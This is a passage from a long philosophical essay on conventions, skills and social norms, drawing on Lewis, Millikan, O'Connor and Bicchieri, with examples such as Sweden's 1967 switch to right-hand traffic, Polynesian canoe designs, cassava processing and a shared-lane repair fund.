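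The options need not start out equally likely to become the convention. Lewis thought that people facing a new problem often pick whichever option stands out, and that precedent then makes it stand out more. In *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, Guala reports an experiment in which groups of three people, who could not talk, each chose between a red button on the left of a screen and a blue one on the right. They earned 10 tokens each if all three matched. Of 141 people, 93 chose red in the first round and 94 after eight rounds. Guala's explanation is that people tend to look first at the left of the screen. A trivial feature of the layout made red about twice as likely as blue to become the convention, though matching on either colour earned the same.

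Some philosophers think that arbitrariness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure by Cailin O'Connor that draws on information theory and depends on how likely each outcome was to emerge. Entropy is a standard measure of this kind. For two outcomes, it is 1 bit if they are equally likely, about 0.92 if one is twice as likely as the other, and 0.08 if one has a 99 per cent chance. On that scale, the choice of red is still almost as arbitrary as a coin toss. O'Connor concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional.

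### Sweden in 1967 and Samoa in 2009

Sweden was stuck in something like the worse equilibrium. It drove on the left, while its land neighbours, Norway and Finland, drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, as cars for right-hand traffic do. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters still chose to stay on the left. They may have been thinking of the burden of changing, which the payoffs of 3 and 2 don't include. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963.

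The switch to driving on the right took place on Sunday, 3 September 1967. The authorities kept most private traffic off the roads from one to six in the morning. Anyone still driving had to stop at 4.50, move carefully to the right-hand side, stop again and wait until 5.00. The whole country went from 0 to 100 per cent in the table above while the cars stood still, and so avoided the dangerous percentages in between.

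On the Monday, police recorded 125 traffic accidents, compared with between 130 and 198 on earlier Mondays. Deaths on Swedish roads fell by 18 per cent, from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, but rose to 1,262 in 1968. If driving on the right had been much safer, the improvement should have lasted. More probably, people drove carefully because the roads felt strange, and lower temporary speed limits helped. The figures are good evidence that a well-prepared change need not cause a surge in deaths or accidents. They are weaker evidence about which side is better, because the amount of traffic was also changing.

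Samoa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left at six in the morning on Monday, 7 September 2009. It had driven on the right since German colonial rule, but its government wanted people to be able to import cheap used cars from Australia and New Zealand, which drive on the left. Opponents went to court, and bus owners complained that their doors would open into the middle of the road. For the switch, the government declared a two-day holiday, lowered speed limits and banned alcohol sales for three days. Reports from the first day described slow traffic and no serious accidents. Samoa has fewer than a quarter of a million people, so one quiet day is weak evidence about safety, but it does show that nearly everyone changed sides at once.

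Sweden switched to driving on the right to match its neighbours and its cars, and Samoa switched to the left to match the cars it hoped to buy. In both countries, the government set the date for the change. The switch did not begin with a growing minority of drivers who eventually led the rest to change sides, as it would in Young's model.

### What traffic law adds

A driver who keeps left in the United States risks a fine as well as a crash, but Lewis argues that the fines make no important difference. If he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, with or without a highway patrol. In his view, punishments are superfluous when they agree with the convention, and drivers would ignore them if they went against it. Guala says the same of Italy, where "except a few fools" nobody keeps right for fear of the police.

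Whether Lewis is right depends on the size of the fine relative to the harm of a crash. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, suppose that keeping left brings an average fine worth *f* per meeting. The threshold for moving to the right then falls from 2/5 to (2 − *f*)/5. A fine of 0.5 lowers it to 30 per cent, and both equilibria remain. A fine above 2 removes the left-hand equilibrium, because a driver would rather crash than pay it, even when everyone else keeps left. This is an absurd description of real drivers. If the payoff from a crash is −100 instead of 0, the fine would have to exceed 102 to remove that equilibrium. Lewis's answer therefore holds for any fine that a government is likely to impose.

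Law matters much more when people have to choose a side, or change it. By five o'clock on that Sunday morning, Swedish drivers had years of experience of one another keeping left. They switched to the right because the government had told everyone to, and each knew that the others had heard. Drivers normally learn where to expect oncoming cars from years of precedent, but this time they learned it from the announcement. After the switch, each driver had reason enough to stay on the right because the others did.

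Lewis describes four campers who agree on where each will look for firewood: Morgan to the north, Jones to the east, Owen to the south and Griffith to the west. At first they may keep to this because they promised. Years later they have forgotten the promise, and Thomas, who never made it, has replaced Morgan. Each man still searches in his usual direction because he will have that ground to himself. A Swede who learned to drive in 1990, years after the country switched to driving on the right, is in the same position as Thomas.

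Speed limits are different because a driver who wants to go faster on an empty motorway gains by doing so, whether or not others obey. Suppose speeding saves the driver time worth £2 and the fine is £100. If the driver cares about nothing else, keeping to the limit is worthwhile only if the chance of a fine is more than 1 in 50. Without enforcement, or some concern for safety or the law, a driver who wants to go faster would have no reason to keep to the limit.

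Driving speed also involves some coordination. In dense traffic it is easier and safer to drive about as fast as the surrounding cars, and that speed is often above the limit. The speed drivers settle on may therefore be partly a convention, even though the limit depends on sanctions.

Traffic lights fall in between. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets a payoff of 2 and the second gets 1. If both go or both wait, they get 0. Without a light or a rule, there is an equilibrium in which each goes with probability 2/3. Both then go 4/9 of the time and both wait 1/9 of the time, and each gets only 2/3 on average. If a light picks one of them at random to go first, each gets 3/2 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the light when the other obeys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same calculation for two people choosing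 between restaurants, and reports that Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf regard conventions in general as equilibria of this kind, in which people tie their actions to a shared signal. But the calculation assumes that there is another car. At a deserted crossing there is nothing to coordinate, and a driver who waits at red does so from habit, principle or fear of a camera.

### Where Lewis and Millikan disagree

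The two accounts agree about ordinary drivers but disagree about marginal cases, such as the driver who keeps right only to avoid collisions. Lewis considers this driver a model participant, since the wish to avoid a collision and the expectation that others will keep right are what sustain the convention. Millikan calls the driver's behaviour a skill, though one that takes its form from precedent.

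A newcomer who has never seen a road before and simply steers away from oncoming traffic has no expectations about drivers in general, and so does not yet meet Lewis's conditions. But the newcomer ends up on the right because the other drivers are there, and would have ended up on the left if they had been on the left. This is reproduction by fitting, as with the nut and the bolt, so Millikan's definition can cover the newcomer's choice of side from the start.

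Lewis's and Millikan's accounts disagree in the opposite direction about the first hour of right-hand traffic in Sweden. Drivers conformed, expected conformity and preferred it, so most of Lewis's clauses were met immediately. But drivers were not yet copying one another, so by Millikan's standard they were following a regulation. It became a convention as later drivers copied earlier ones.

Lewis's definition also leaves out patterns that coordinate nothing. Millikan accepts these as conventions and denies that conventions need any rational basis. A good example is retirement at 65 in the United States, which Young calls a norm. The social security system originally encouraged people to retire at that age. In the early 1960s a change in the law made the expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, yet retirements kept bunching at 65 until well into the 1990s. Young's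 explanation is that 65 had become the "normal" age, and people used it as a convenient way to make a personal decision. Some may have wanted to retire along with their friends, which would be coordination. The others were following precedent, and it made no difference to them whether a stranger in another state did the same.

Other patterns help people avoid trouble without meeting Lewis's requirement that everyone prefer general conformity. The economist Robert Sugden gives the rule that whoever already has a thing keeps it and anyone else gives way. Drivers follow this rule with parking spaces. If a fight would do more harm than a space is worth, drivers do best to keep the spaces they have and leave other people's alone. But a driver who holds a space would prefer that the others give theirs up on request. Sugden and Vanderschraaf therefore drop Lewis's requirement but keep most of the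 rest of his analysis.

Tyler Burge's objection concerns what the participants know. He describes an isolated society that thinks its language is the only possible one. A driving equivalent would be a valley whose people keep right and believe that God made it impossible to drive safely on the left. They would soon learn to keep left if everyone else did, so a defender of Lewis could say that they have the required preference without ever having thought about it. But Lewis also requires the alternative to be common knowledge, and these people would deny that there is one.

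Burge holds that a practice can be arbitrary whatever its participants believe about the alternatives. He adds that "inertia, superstition, and ignorance" help keep conventions stable, along with self-interest. Both Burge's view and Millikan's would count the valley as having a convention, which seems right. A government that wanted the valley to change sides would face the same problem of getting everyone to switch together, and would also have to address the residents' theological objections.

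Burge's villagers know that their neighbours speak as they do. The philosopher Megan Stotts argues that people can take part in a convention without knowing even this, and that the point matters most for the meanings of words. The word "quite" can illustrate this. Many British speakers use "quite good" to mean "fairly good", while Americans tend to use it to mean "very good". A British speaker may have picked up the British use as a child and never noticed it, and so would give the wrong answer if asked how other people use the word. The use is still copied and arbitrary, but Lewis's expectation clause excludes it, as do the accounts of several of his successors.

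Millikan's definition can account for "quite", but Stotts thinks she too goes wrong, by holding that most conventions of language involve coordination and by relying on a complicated idea of reproduction. Stotts proposes that doing A is conventional in a group if people widely copy one another in doing A as a way of doing B, when other ways of doing B are equally good and equally accessible. For drivers, A is keeping right and B is getting past oncoming cars.

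This is simpler than either rival, but "equally good" needs explaining. For one driver on an American road, keeping left is dangerous. It is as good as keeping right only if everyone does it. To count driving on one side as a convention, we have to compare what whole groups might do, as Lewis did when he asked what drivers would prefer if all but one kept left.

Another proposal brings Millikan's definition closer to Lewis's. It keeps her conditions about reproduction and the weight of precedent, but counts more things as precedents and requires that a convention involve coordination. Driving on the right and cutting nuts to fit bolts would still qualify. Retiring at 65 would qualify only when people do it to match their friends.

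The amendment identifies a real difference. A person who retires at 63 loses nothing by being unusual, whereas a driver who is alone in keeping left may die. Conventions that coordinate people should therefore be harder to change than those that do not, and the two-fifths calculation applies only to the coordinating kind. But if the definition of a convention required coordination, there would be no word for what the two groups have in common, which is that people would be doing something else if their predecessors had. It seems better to call both conventions and to ask of each whether anyone loses by departing from it alone.

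### Conventions with oneself

Lewis, Burge and Stotts all define conventions as belonging to groups. The philosopher Andrei Marmor argued in 1996 that nobody can have a convention alone. He said that coordination problems arise because people don't know what others will do, and that a person doesn't have this kind of ignorance about their own past behaviour.

Cailin O'Connor replies in *Convention for One* (2026) that people forget. In one of her examples, Kate has to take a pill well before breakfast and takes it in the night if she happens to wake up. By morning she cannot remember whether she has taken it, so she starts tipping the bottle over once she has. She can then tell from the bottle in the morning what she knew in the night. She could just as well have left it upright to mean "taken" and on its side to mean "not yet", as long as she used the same code at both times. This has the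 structure of Lewis's signalling problems, in which one person sees how things are, another has to act, and any agreed signal would do.

In other examples, people divide work with themselves at different times. Tori has three cats that need feeding once a day, before or after work. She always feeds them just before bed, so she doesn't have to wonder whether she fed them in the morning. In 1975 Lewis compared such cases to a convention among different "time-slices of the same man", but he seems to have regarded them as unusual and not literally conventions, whereas O'Connor thinks they are very common.

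Kate's case is a good answer to Marmor because it includes the ignorance he thought was missing. Some of the other cases work differently. Ryan keeps chickens in a coop with two doors, and in winter he always uses the front one because he has already trodden down the snow on that path. He remembers which door he used yesterday, but his earlier choices affect his later ones through the snow. O'Connor counts this as coordination too, since Ryan does better by repeating himself and either door would have worked. She also includes Banin, who learned Python for one project and stays with it because learning another programming language would take effort. Banin's habit is close to an ordinary skill, and O'Connor accepts that some of her cases are borderline.

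Someone could still insist that conventions are social by definition, and O'Connor grants that she has no decisive reply. She argues that the cases resemble Lewis's too closely to leave out. They also pass Millikan's test if a person's own earlier acts can serve as precedents, since Kate would use the opposite code today if she had started with it.

O'Connor expects personal conventions to be less stable than shared ones, because only one person has to change. A commuter who always parks on the third level of a car park, to find the car again in the evening, is solving the same sort of problem as drivers who keep right. But the commuter can switch to the fourth level tomorrow just by carrying a note as a reminder.

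## Skilled craft: copied behaviour that is kept because it works

People usually learn to cut bread the way they learn to say "hello", by watching others and doing the same. But someone who switches from a bread knife to a fork gets worse slices every day, whereas a commuter who switches from the third level of the car park to the fourth loses nothing, as long as the note is still there in the evening.

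Millikan accepts that people hand skills down by copying and instruction, but she does not count them as conventions, because they continue to be copied for what she calls their "intrinsically superior capacity to perform certain functions" rather than because of the weight of precedent. Most crafts owe some of their features to function and others to precedent.

### Bread knives, toasters and flatbread

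People cut bread with a knife because it works, not because others do the same. A fork would mangle a loaf even if every household used one. The thickness of a slice, however, is partly a matter of precedent. Very thin slices fall apart and very thick ones are hard to bite, but many thicknesses in between would work. A slice about a centimetre thick is handy partly because it fits a toaster, and manufacturers make toaster slots to fit such slices. If people had always cut their bread a little thicker, the slots would probably be wider.

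Millikan warns that "not all cultural variation results from differences in conventions". Her own examples concern moral conviction and law, but skills provide examples too. People who eat flatbread mostly tear it, and people who eat large crusty loaves mostly cut them. This difference comes from the bread, since a family that switched from one kind to the other would soon change its method, even if no neighbour showed it how.

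### Rival schools of violin playing

Violin teachers pass on different ways of holding the bow. In the Russian hold, for example, the index finger reaches farther over the stick than in the Franco-Belgian hold. Millikan treats such techniques as borderline because they have subtly different musical effects, although each school's techniques together accomplish much the same as another's.

The precedent test requires a violinist who knows both holds. That player might choose between them for functional reasons, such as the sound or the shape of their own hand. Most students, though, take up their teacher's hold, and would have learned the other one from a teacher who used it. If someone invented a hold that was clearly better than both, ambitious players would have reason to adopt it whatever their colleagues did, though perhaps slowly, because a new hold takes long practice to learn.

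Millikan's remark about taking a school's techniques together also complicates the advice to examine one feature at a time, which worked well for bolts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hold and an arm position from the same school produce a sound rated 10, and that mixing schools lowers the rating to 7. A player who changes only the hold or only the arm position gets a worse sound, so each existing technique looks better than the alternative when tested alone. But a player who changes both still gets a 10 after practice. The choice of school can therefore depend on precedent even though each technique seems to have a good reason behind it.

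Violinists in an orchestra also have to coordinate. The players in a section normally move their bows up and down together, following marks their leader has put in the music. A soloist can ignore these marks, and nobody in the audience will mind.

### Equally serviceable ways of making a thing

In articles published from the late 1970s onwards, the archaeologist James Sackett called choices like those of the violin schools *isochrestic* variation, from Greek words meaning "equal in use". He argued that style lies in how a pot is made as well as in its painting, whereas archaeologists had often looked for style in the decoration and for function in the pot itself. There are usually several serviceable ways to do each part of a job, and artisans tend to know only the few their teachers taught them. Two unconnected groups are unlikely to make the same long series of choices, so even a plain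 tool can help identify its makers.

Handsaws are a good modern example. European and American carpenters traditionally cut on the push stroke, and Japanese carpenters on the pull.

| Feature of a handsaw | What mainly explains it |
|---|---|
| Hard steel teeth | Function: soft teeth go blunt |
| Teeth bent alternately left and right | Function: the cut is wider than the blade, so the blade does not jam |
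| Cutting on the push or on the pull | Precedent: both strokes cut wood well |
| Thickness of the blade | Function, once the stroke is settled |

A thin blade buckles when pushed hard but stays straight when pulled. Japanese saws cut on the pull stroke, so their blades can be thinner and make a narrower cut. As with the violin, the parts must suit each other to work, and precedent explains much of why a carpenter uses one set of parts rather than the other. The two sets may not work equally well, since some Western woodworkers now buy Japanese saws for fine joints.

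Sackett disagreed with the anthropologist Polly Wiessner about what such choices mean to the people who make them. Wiessner studied arrowheads among San groups in the Kalahari, whose members could tell their own group's arrows from those of others. She argued that the makers used style to communicate who they were. Sackett thought such differences could arise just because people made arrows as they had learned to. Recognition alone does not show which of them was right, since people can recognise a neighbour's accent even when the neighbour isn't trying to signal anything.

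His idea is hard to apply to old objects because someone has to judge whether two ways of making a thing worked equally well. A lashing that looks arbitrary in a museum may have suited the local rope.

### Polynesian canoes

Boats show the difference between features kept because they work and features kept for other reasons, since only some of a boat's features affect how it fares at sea. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain wrote that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Builders copy every boat from another boat, he observed, and a very badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it.

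A century later, Rogers and Ehrlich tested a version of this idea in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, using canoes from ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. One people had settled Polynesia, beginning some 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and its descendants then lived in relative isolation. Rogers and Ehrlich used a canoe survey published in the 1930s to record which of 134 design features each island group had. They classed 96 features as functional, meaning that these might affect the crew's survival, and the other 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads, inlaid shell and painted paddles.

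They then calculated two distances between each pair of island groups, one for each kind of feature. Each distance is the number of features that only one group has, divided by the number that at least one has. For example, if one group has features A, B and C, and the other has B, C and D, two of the four features occur in only one group, so the distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

Symbolic features differed more between island groups than functional features did. The eleven groups make 55 pairs, but each group appears in ten of them, so ordinary statistical tests exaggerate the evidence. To avoid this, Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the features 10,000 times and repeated the comparison. Only 56 of the shuffles, or about 1 in 180, gave a difference as large as the real one. Island groups with similar functional features, such as hulls, did not tend to have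 similar symbolic features, such as decorations.

Rogers and Ehrlich conclude that functional features changed more slowly, presumably because canoes with harmful changes caught fewer fish or failed to come back. In some simulations of ocean voyages, the death rate was around half. They allow that builders may also have selected designs by taking care to keep those that worked. Either way, these features were kept because they worked. But they had predicted only that the rates would differ, in either direction, so the result is a less demanding test of the theory than it might seem.

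Slow change alone is also poor evidence of skill. British engineers kept Whitworth's screw thread for about a century because of precedent, and fashions in clothes change every year although people copy them. Rogers and Ehrlich suggest that islanders may have changed their decorations on purpose, to distinguish themselves from other groups. Some features labelled "functional" may also reflect the kind of choice Sackett described. Methods of lashing the outrigger, the float that steadies a canoe, varied greatly from place to place, and nobody now knows whether they suited particular waves or materials.

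Beheim and Bell (2011) reworked the data in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*. They report a criticism that many processes besides selection could have produced the 2008 result. After they merged or dropped features based on how canoes are built, 65 remained. They then compared 27 statistical models that predicted an island group's features from its ancestry, its environment, both or neither. For the features as a whole, models with both did best by a wide margin. None of the models explained decoration well, but only four decorative features were left, too few to conclude much about decoration in general.

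Canoes in New Zealand show why the environment matters. On islands with narrow trees, a dugout canoe capsized easily unless it had an outrigger or a second hull. Settlers in New Zealand found trees so large that a single hull was stable, and both devices eventually disappeared there, along with regular long voyages. The Maori had a practical reason to abandon the outrigger that the Tahitians lacked, but a list of canoe types would show only that the two peoples' canoes differed, as it might if they had followed different conventions.

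The working parts of canoes still show signs of their ancestry. In *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009) looked for traces of migration and exchange in canoe designs, and got stronger results from functional features than from symbolic ones. We would expect this if builders copied hulls faithfully and changed them only with care. A feature can be copied over a long period and still survive because it helps the canoe float.

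### Techniques whose users do not know why they work

A technique can last because it works, even if nobody designed it to. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, applies Millikan's account of proper functions to artefacts and argues that their makers' intentions do not determine what they are for. Synthetic dye came out of a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. The ice lolly began when Frank Epperson left a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. In both cases somebody noticed a good result and repeated it on purpose.

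A practice is harder to explain when people cannot see its good result. Bitter cassava, a root crop from South America, contains compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. But the remaining cyanide can cause goitre and nerve damage after years of eating cassava, and by then hardly anyone would connect the illness with a skipped step.

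A woman who wanted to save time might therefore skip the two days of waiting, feel perfectly well and conclude that the wait was useless. Henrich argues that she does better to trust what her mother did. If her mother had left the solids for one day, she would do the same, so her behaviour passes the precedent test. But on his account the practice as a whole survives because people who processed cassava thoroughly stayed healthier, and others learned or descended from them.

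This makes cassava processing a skill in the population, although each cook follows precedent. Matczak notes that on Millikan's account people can follow a convention without knowing its purpose. The cassava case shows that the same is evidently true of a skill, so people's ignorance of a behaviour's purpose does not show which of the two it is. To tell them apart, we have to ask what would happen to a group that behaved differently. A group could answer the telephone with another word without harm, but one that shortened its cassava processing would become ill over the years.

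A community might keep a shorter, less safe method of preparing cassava for a long time. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa, and some communities there still suffer from cyanide poisoning centuries later. Many outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis of the legs linked to cassava, have followed droughts or wars, when hungry people cut short the usual soaking. So selection on such practices can be slow and incomplete. Tukanoan cooks know which varieties are poisonous, but they may not know which steps matter, and a step that does nothing could survive for generations among the useful ones.

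In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich attribute much of humanity's spread across the globe to the gradual cultural evolution of technologies suited to local conditions. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether such improvement requires understanding. They gave volunteers a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to position the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The best arrangement is not obvious, because weights near the axle make the wheel easier to turn, but an off-centre weight can give it a push at the start.

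The volunteers worked in chains of five people, and each had five attempts. In 14 of the chains, each person after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the speeds these produced. In another 14, they also received the previous person's written theory of how the wheel worked. The volunteers then looked at pictures of pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

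The wheels became faster along the chains, but later volunteers were no better at the predictions than earlier ones. Passing on theories made no noticeable difference to speed. Most theories mentioned only one of the two relevant principles, and people who received such a theory tended to explore fewer arrangements and neglect the other principle. The experiment is good evidence that a group can improve a device without explicitly understanding it, at least over a few steps.

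François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion in 2021. In a partial replication, they found that understanding did grow as the wheels improved. They argued that people reason about how a device works when they copy it, and that this reasoning matters for technical progress. The two results suggest that findings depend on how researchers measure understanding and on the details of the task. Evidence from a real craft falls between the two results. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported, also in 2021, that Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania understood some aspects of their bows' mechanics but not others.

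The wheel is also much easier than cassava in one respect, because volunteers learned the speed of each wheel at once. They could keep good arrangements and drop bad ones without knowing why they were good. The cook has to wait years for her result and may never recognise it, so she has to rely more on copying faithfully.

### Children who copy useless steps

Children copy more faithfully than a task seems to require. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in a lower opening to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly left that step out, but the children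 kept copying it.

Psychologists call this *overimitation*. Derek Lyons and colleagues found in 2007 that it persisted even after they had trained children to point out unnecessary actions and told them not to copy anything silly. They proposed that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how the object works. If so, the children are trying to learn a skill and copy more than the skill requires. Another explanation is that they see the extra step as the local way of doing things, which would fit with the finding that some children protest when a puppet leaves a step out.

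Cristine Legare and colleagues have tried to separate these possibilities by changing the cues. In a 2015 study, four- to six-year-olds watched an adult perform a series of actions. Some heard the actions described in terms of a goal, and others heard that everyone always does it this way. The second group was less likely to make up variations. In a related experiment, the cue was in the actions themselves. Children copied more exactly when the objects finished where they had started, leaving no visible result, than when the actions accomplished something.

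Clegg and Legare (2016) compared 142 children aged six to eight in the United States and Vanuatu. An adult made a necklace and included a useless gesture, holding the beads to the forehead. In both countries, children copied more faithfully when the adult presented the task as a convention than as a way to get a necklace. But when the aim was just the necklace, children in Vanuatu copied more of the useless actions than American children did. Clegg and Legare suggest that parents in Vanuatu may value conformity more.

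These experiments show that children are sensitive to the difference between "this is how we do it" and "this is how to get it done", but not that they sort every action correctly. The cassava cook might mistake a useful step for a ritual, and she would still be wise to copy it exactly. Overimitation is also stronger in some places than in others. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported in 2015 that children of the Aka, a foraging people in the Congo Basin, overimitated little. Aka children still learn many practical skills, so copying every useless step cannot be the only way to acquire a craft.

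### Conventionality by degrees

Violins, saws and canoes suggest that function and precedent can both help keep a behaviour going, in different proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis already allowed for degrees of a kind by measuring how far the members of a group satisfied the clauses of his definition. O'Connor's *Measuring Conventionality* (2020) instead uses entropy to measure how easily a group could have ended up with a different solution, as in the example of the red and blue buttons.

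If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and having more than two outcomes can raise it above 1.

To see how function matters, suppose weavers often finish one another's cloth, so two weavers do well only if they tie the same knot. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both tie the old knot, *x* if both tie the new one, and nothing if they differ. As with the two sides of the road, the new knot does better once more than 1/(1 + *x*) of the weavers use it. If weavers gradually imitate whoever is doing better, and every starting share is equally likely, the new knot wins with probability *x*/(1 + *x*).

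| Payoff of the new knot (old knot = 1) | Chance that the new knot wins | Conventionality in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.47 |

A knot nine times as good as its rival is still partly a convention on this measure, because one group in ten would settle on the worse one. Unlike the knot, a tool for cutting bread doesn't have to match what other people use, so if everyone tries both tools and keeps the better one, they all end up using the knife whatever they started with, and the score is 0.

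O'Connor also applies the measure to real crafts, using a survey of which sex does which kind of work in 185 societies. Only men hunted large aquatic animals, which gives a score of 0. Spinning scores 0.52, which corresponds to a split of about 88 to 12, with women doing most of it. Making leather goods scores 0.99, because men did it in some societies and women in others, almost equally often. The scores support O'Connor's view that a division of labour can have a partly functional explanation and still be largely arbitrary, and that the proportions vary from task to task.

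The scores depend heavily on how an observer describes the options. Suppose that 99 villages in 100 cut their bread with a knife and one uses a wire. The score is 0.08. If half of the knives have toothed blades and half have plain ones, and the observer counts these as separate options, the score rises to 1.07, although the villagers' behaviour is the same. That is higher than the score for the side of the road. O'Connor acknowledges the problem and answers that the description should suit the question. That is reasonable, but it means that scores for two crafts are comparable only if both are described in equal detail.

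Differences in surroundings can also raise the score. Some islands have outriggers and others don't, so a survey would make outriggers look rather conventional, although large trees explain much of their absence in New Zealand. A better survey would compare only islands with similar trees, much as O'Connor suggests looking separately at farming societies that use ploughs.

A low score can also mislead. Gasparri (2023), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, distinguishes between how likely a convention is to arise and how good or fitting the behaviour is in itself. Asked where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't agree on a place beforehand, surprisingly many people say Grand Central Station at noon. Another station would serve just as well if both people went there. If nearly every group settled on Grand Central, this choice would score close to the bread knife,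 yet each person would still be going there only because the other was.

The measure also concerns how a practice might have arisen, which may differ from what keeps it going now. Men may work leather in one society because their fathers did, and in another because the neighbours would mock any woman who tried, but the score for leather is 0.99 in either case.

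## Norms: behaviour kept in place by sanctions

Mockery from neighbours may stop a woman from working leather even if the work would pay well. Precedent alone would probably not stop her, just as it seemed too weak to stop people from dropping litter. The difference between sanctions and precedent is clearest in a problem that no convention can solve.

Four households share a private lane. Each can pay £10 into a repair fund, and every £10 spent gives all four households a benefit worth £4 each. A £10 payment therefore produces £16 of benefits, but the household that makes it gets back only £4 and ends up £6 worse off.

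| Other households that pay | Result of paying | Result of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£6 | £0 |
| 1 | −£2 | £4 |
| 2 | £2 | £8 |
| 3 | £6 | £12 |

Each household gains £6 if everyone pays and nothing if nobody does. Yet in every row a household is £6 better off keeping its money. A household that learns its neighbours have always paid therefore still has no selfish reason to pay, unlike a driver, who has reason to do what other drivers do.

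A penalty can make paying the better choice if a household that doesn't pay expects to lose more than £6 as a result. A £12 fine is enough only if the chance of its being applied is above 50 per cent, because at 50 per cent the expected loss is exactly £6. At 60 per cent the expected loss is £7.20, so paying is better by £1.20. Neighbours may impose an equally large loss without a fine if they stop lending the household tools.

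If the households dropped the penalty, each would again gain by not paying, and the lane would fill with potholes. Lewis pointed out that drivers, in contrast, would keep to the usual side even without fines.

Laboratory groups behave much as this arithmetic predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study by Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl in which people could contribute to a common pool. Without punishment, contributions in all the groups fell towards zero. When members could punish one another, they kept contributions up.

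In the table, the households decide only once. If they decide every year, each could pay as long as all the others had paid the year before, and otherwise stop for good. A household that skipped a year would get £12 instead of £6 that year, but nothing in every later year. Paying is then worthwhile if there is always at least an even chance of another year. The threat to stop paying has a similar effect to a fine, although no one has to collect it.

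It is a clumsy threat, however, because a household that withholds its £10 costs every neighbour £4, including those who paid. Henrich and Boyd report in *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001) that in models of this kind, natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. Larger groups seem to need penalties aimed at those who failed to contribute.

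### Norms as solutions to problems

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit sorted norms by the problems they solve. The lane is an example of her first type, the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. Her own example is two soldiers who operate mortars at separate posts during an attack. If both stay, they will probably hold off the enemy, and if both run, the enemy will capture them. But each is safer running, whatever the other does. Military discipline, which punishes desertion, gives them a reason to stay.

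Her second type solves coordination problems. It includes conventions, which develop around recurring problems, and decrees, which an authority issues for a new one. Sweden's 1967 order to drive on the right was a decree. Her third type, norms of partiality, protects an unequal state of affairs, as property rules do when one family owns most of the land and its neighbours want some of it.

This classification helps show what a sanction would have to do. The soldiers need a reason to resist temptation, while drivers mostly need to know which side to use. The classification is less useful for explaining why a particular group has its norms. Many private lanes are full of potholes, although all their residents would benefit from a norm of paying for repairs. Some norms also harm the people who follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to functional explanations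 of norms in general, citing norms that discriminate against women and minorities. Norms of partiality partly answer this objection, since a rule that harms most people may still serve those with the power to enforce it.

### Expectations and attitudes

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by people's beliefs and preferences. On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a *normative expectation*). A household that follows a norm of paying for the lane would pay if it thought that most of its neighbours paid and expected it to pay too. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is different, because most people would do it whatever they thought their neighbours did.

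These expectations can change what people want. Suppose that letting down neighbours who pay, and who expect the same in return, feels as bad as losing £8. When the other three pay, a household that keeps its money now gets the equivalent of £12 − £8 = £4, less than the £6 it gets by paying. When nobody pays or expects anyone to, there is nobody to let down, and a household is still £6 better off keeping its money. Everyone paying and nobody paying are now both equilibria. Bicchieri describes this as a norm turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

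A norm can persist without anyone being punished, but this depends on what people believe about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into a community with strict norms of honesty. Residents will eventually stop expecting honesty from others and see no reason to be honest themselves.

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms by people's attitudes in *Explaining Norms* (2013). A principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. The attitudes may be judgements, emotions or expectations. The definition does not require sanctions, though they usually follow, since people who support a principle will often criticise those who break it. In this theory, the main function of norms is to make people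 accountable to one another, whether or not this helps them cooperate. Southwood and Eriksson have also argued that norms and conventions differ in kind.

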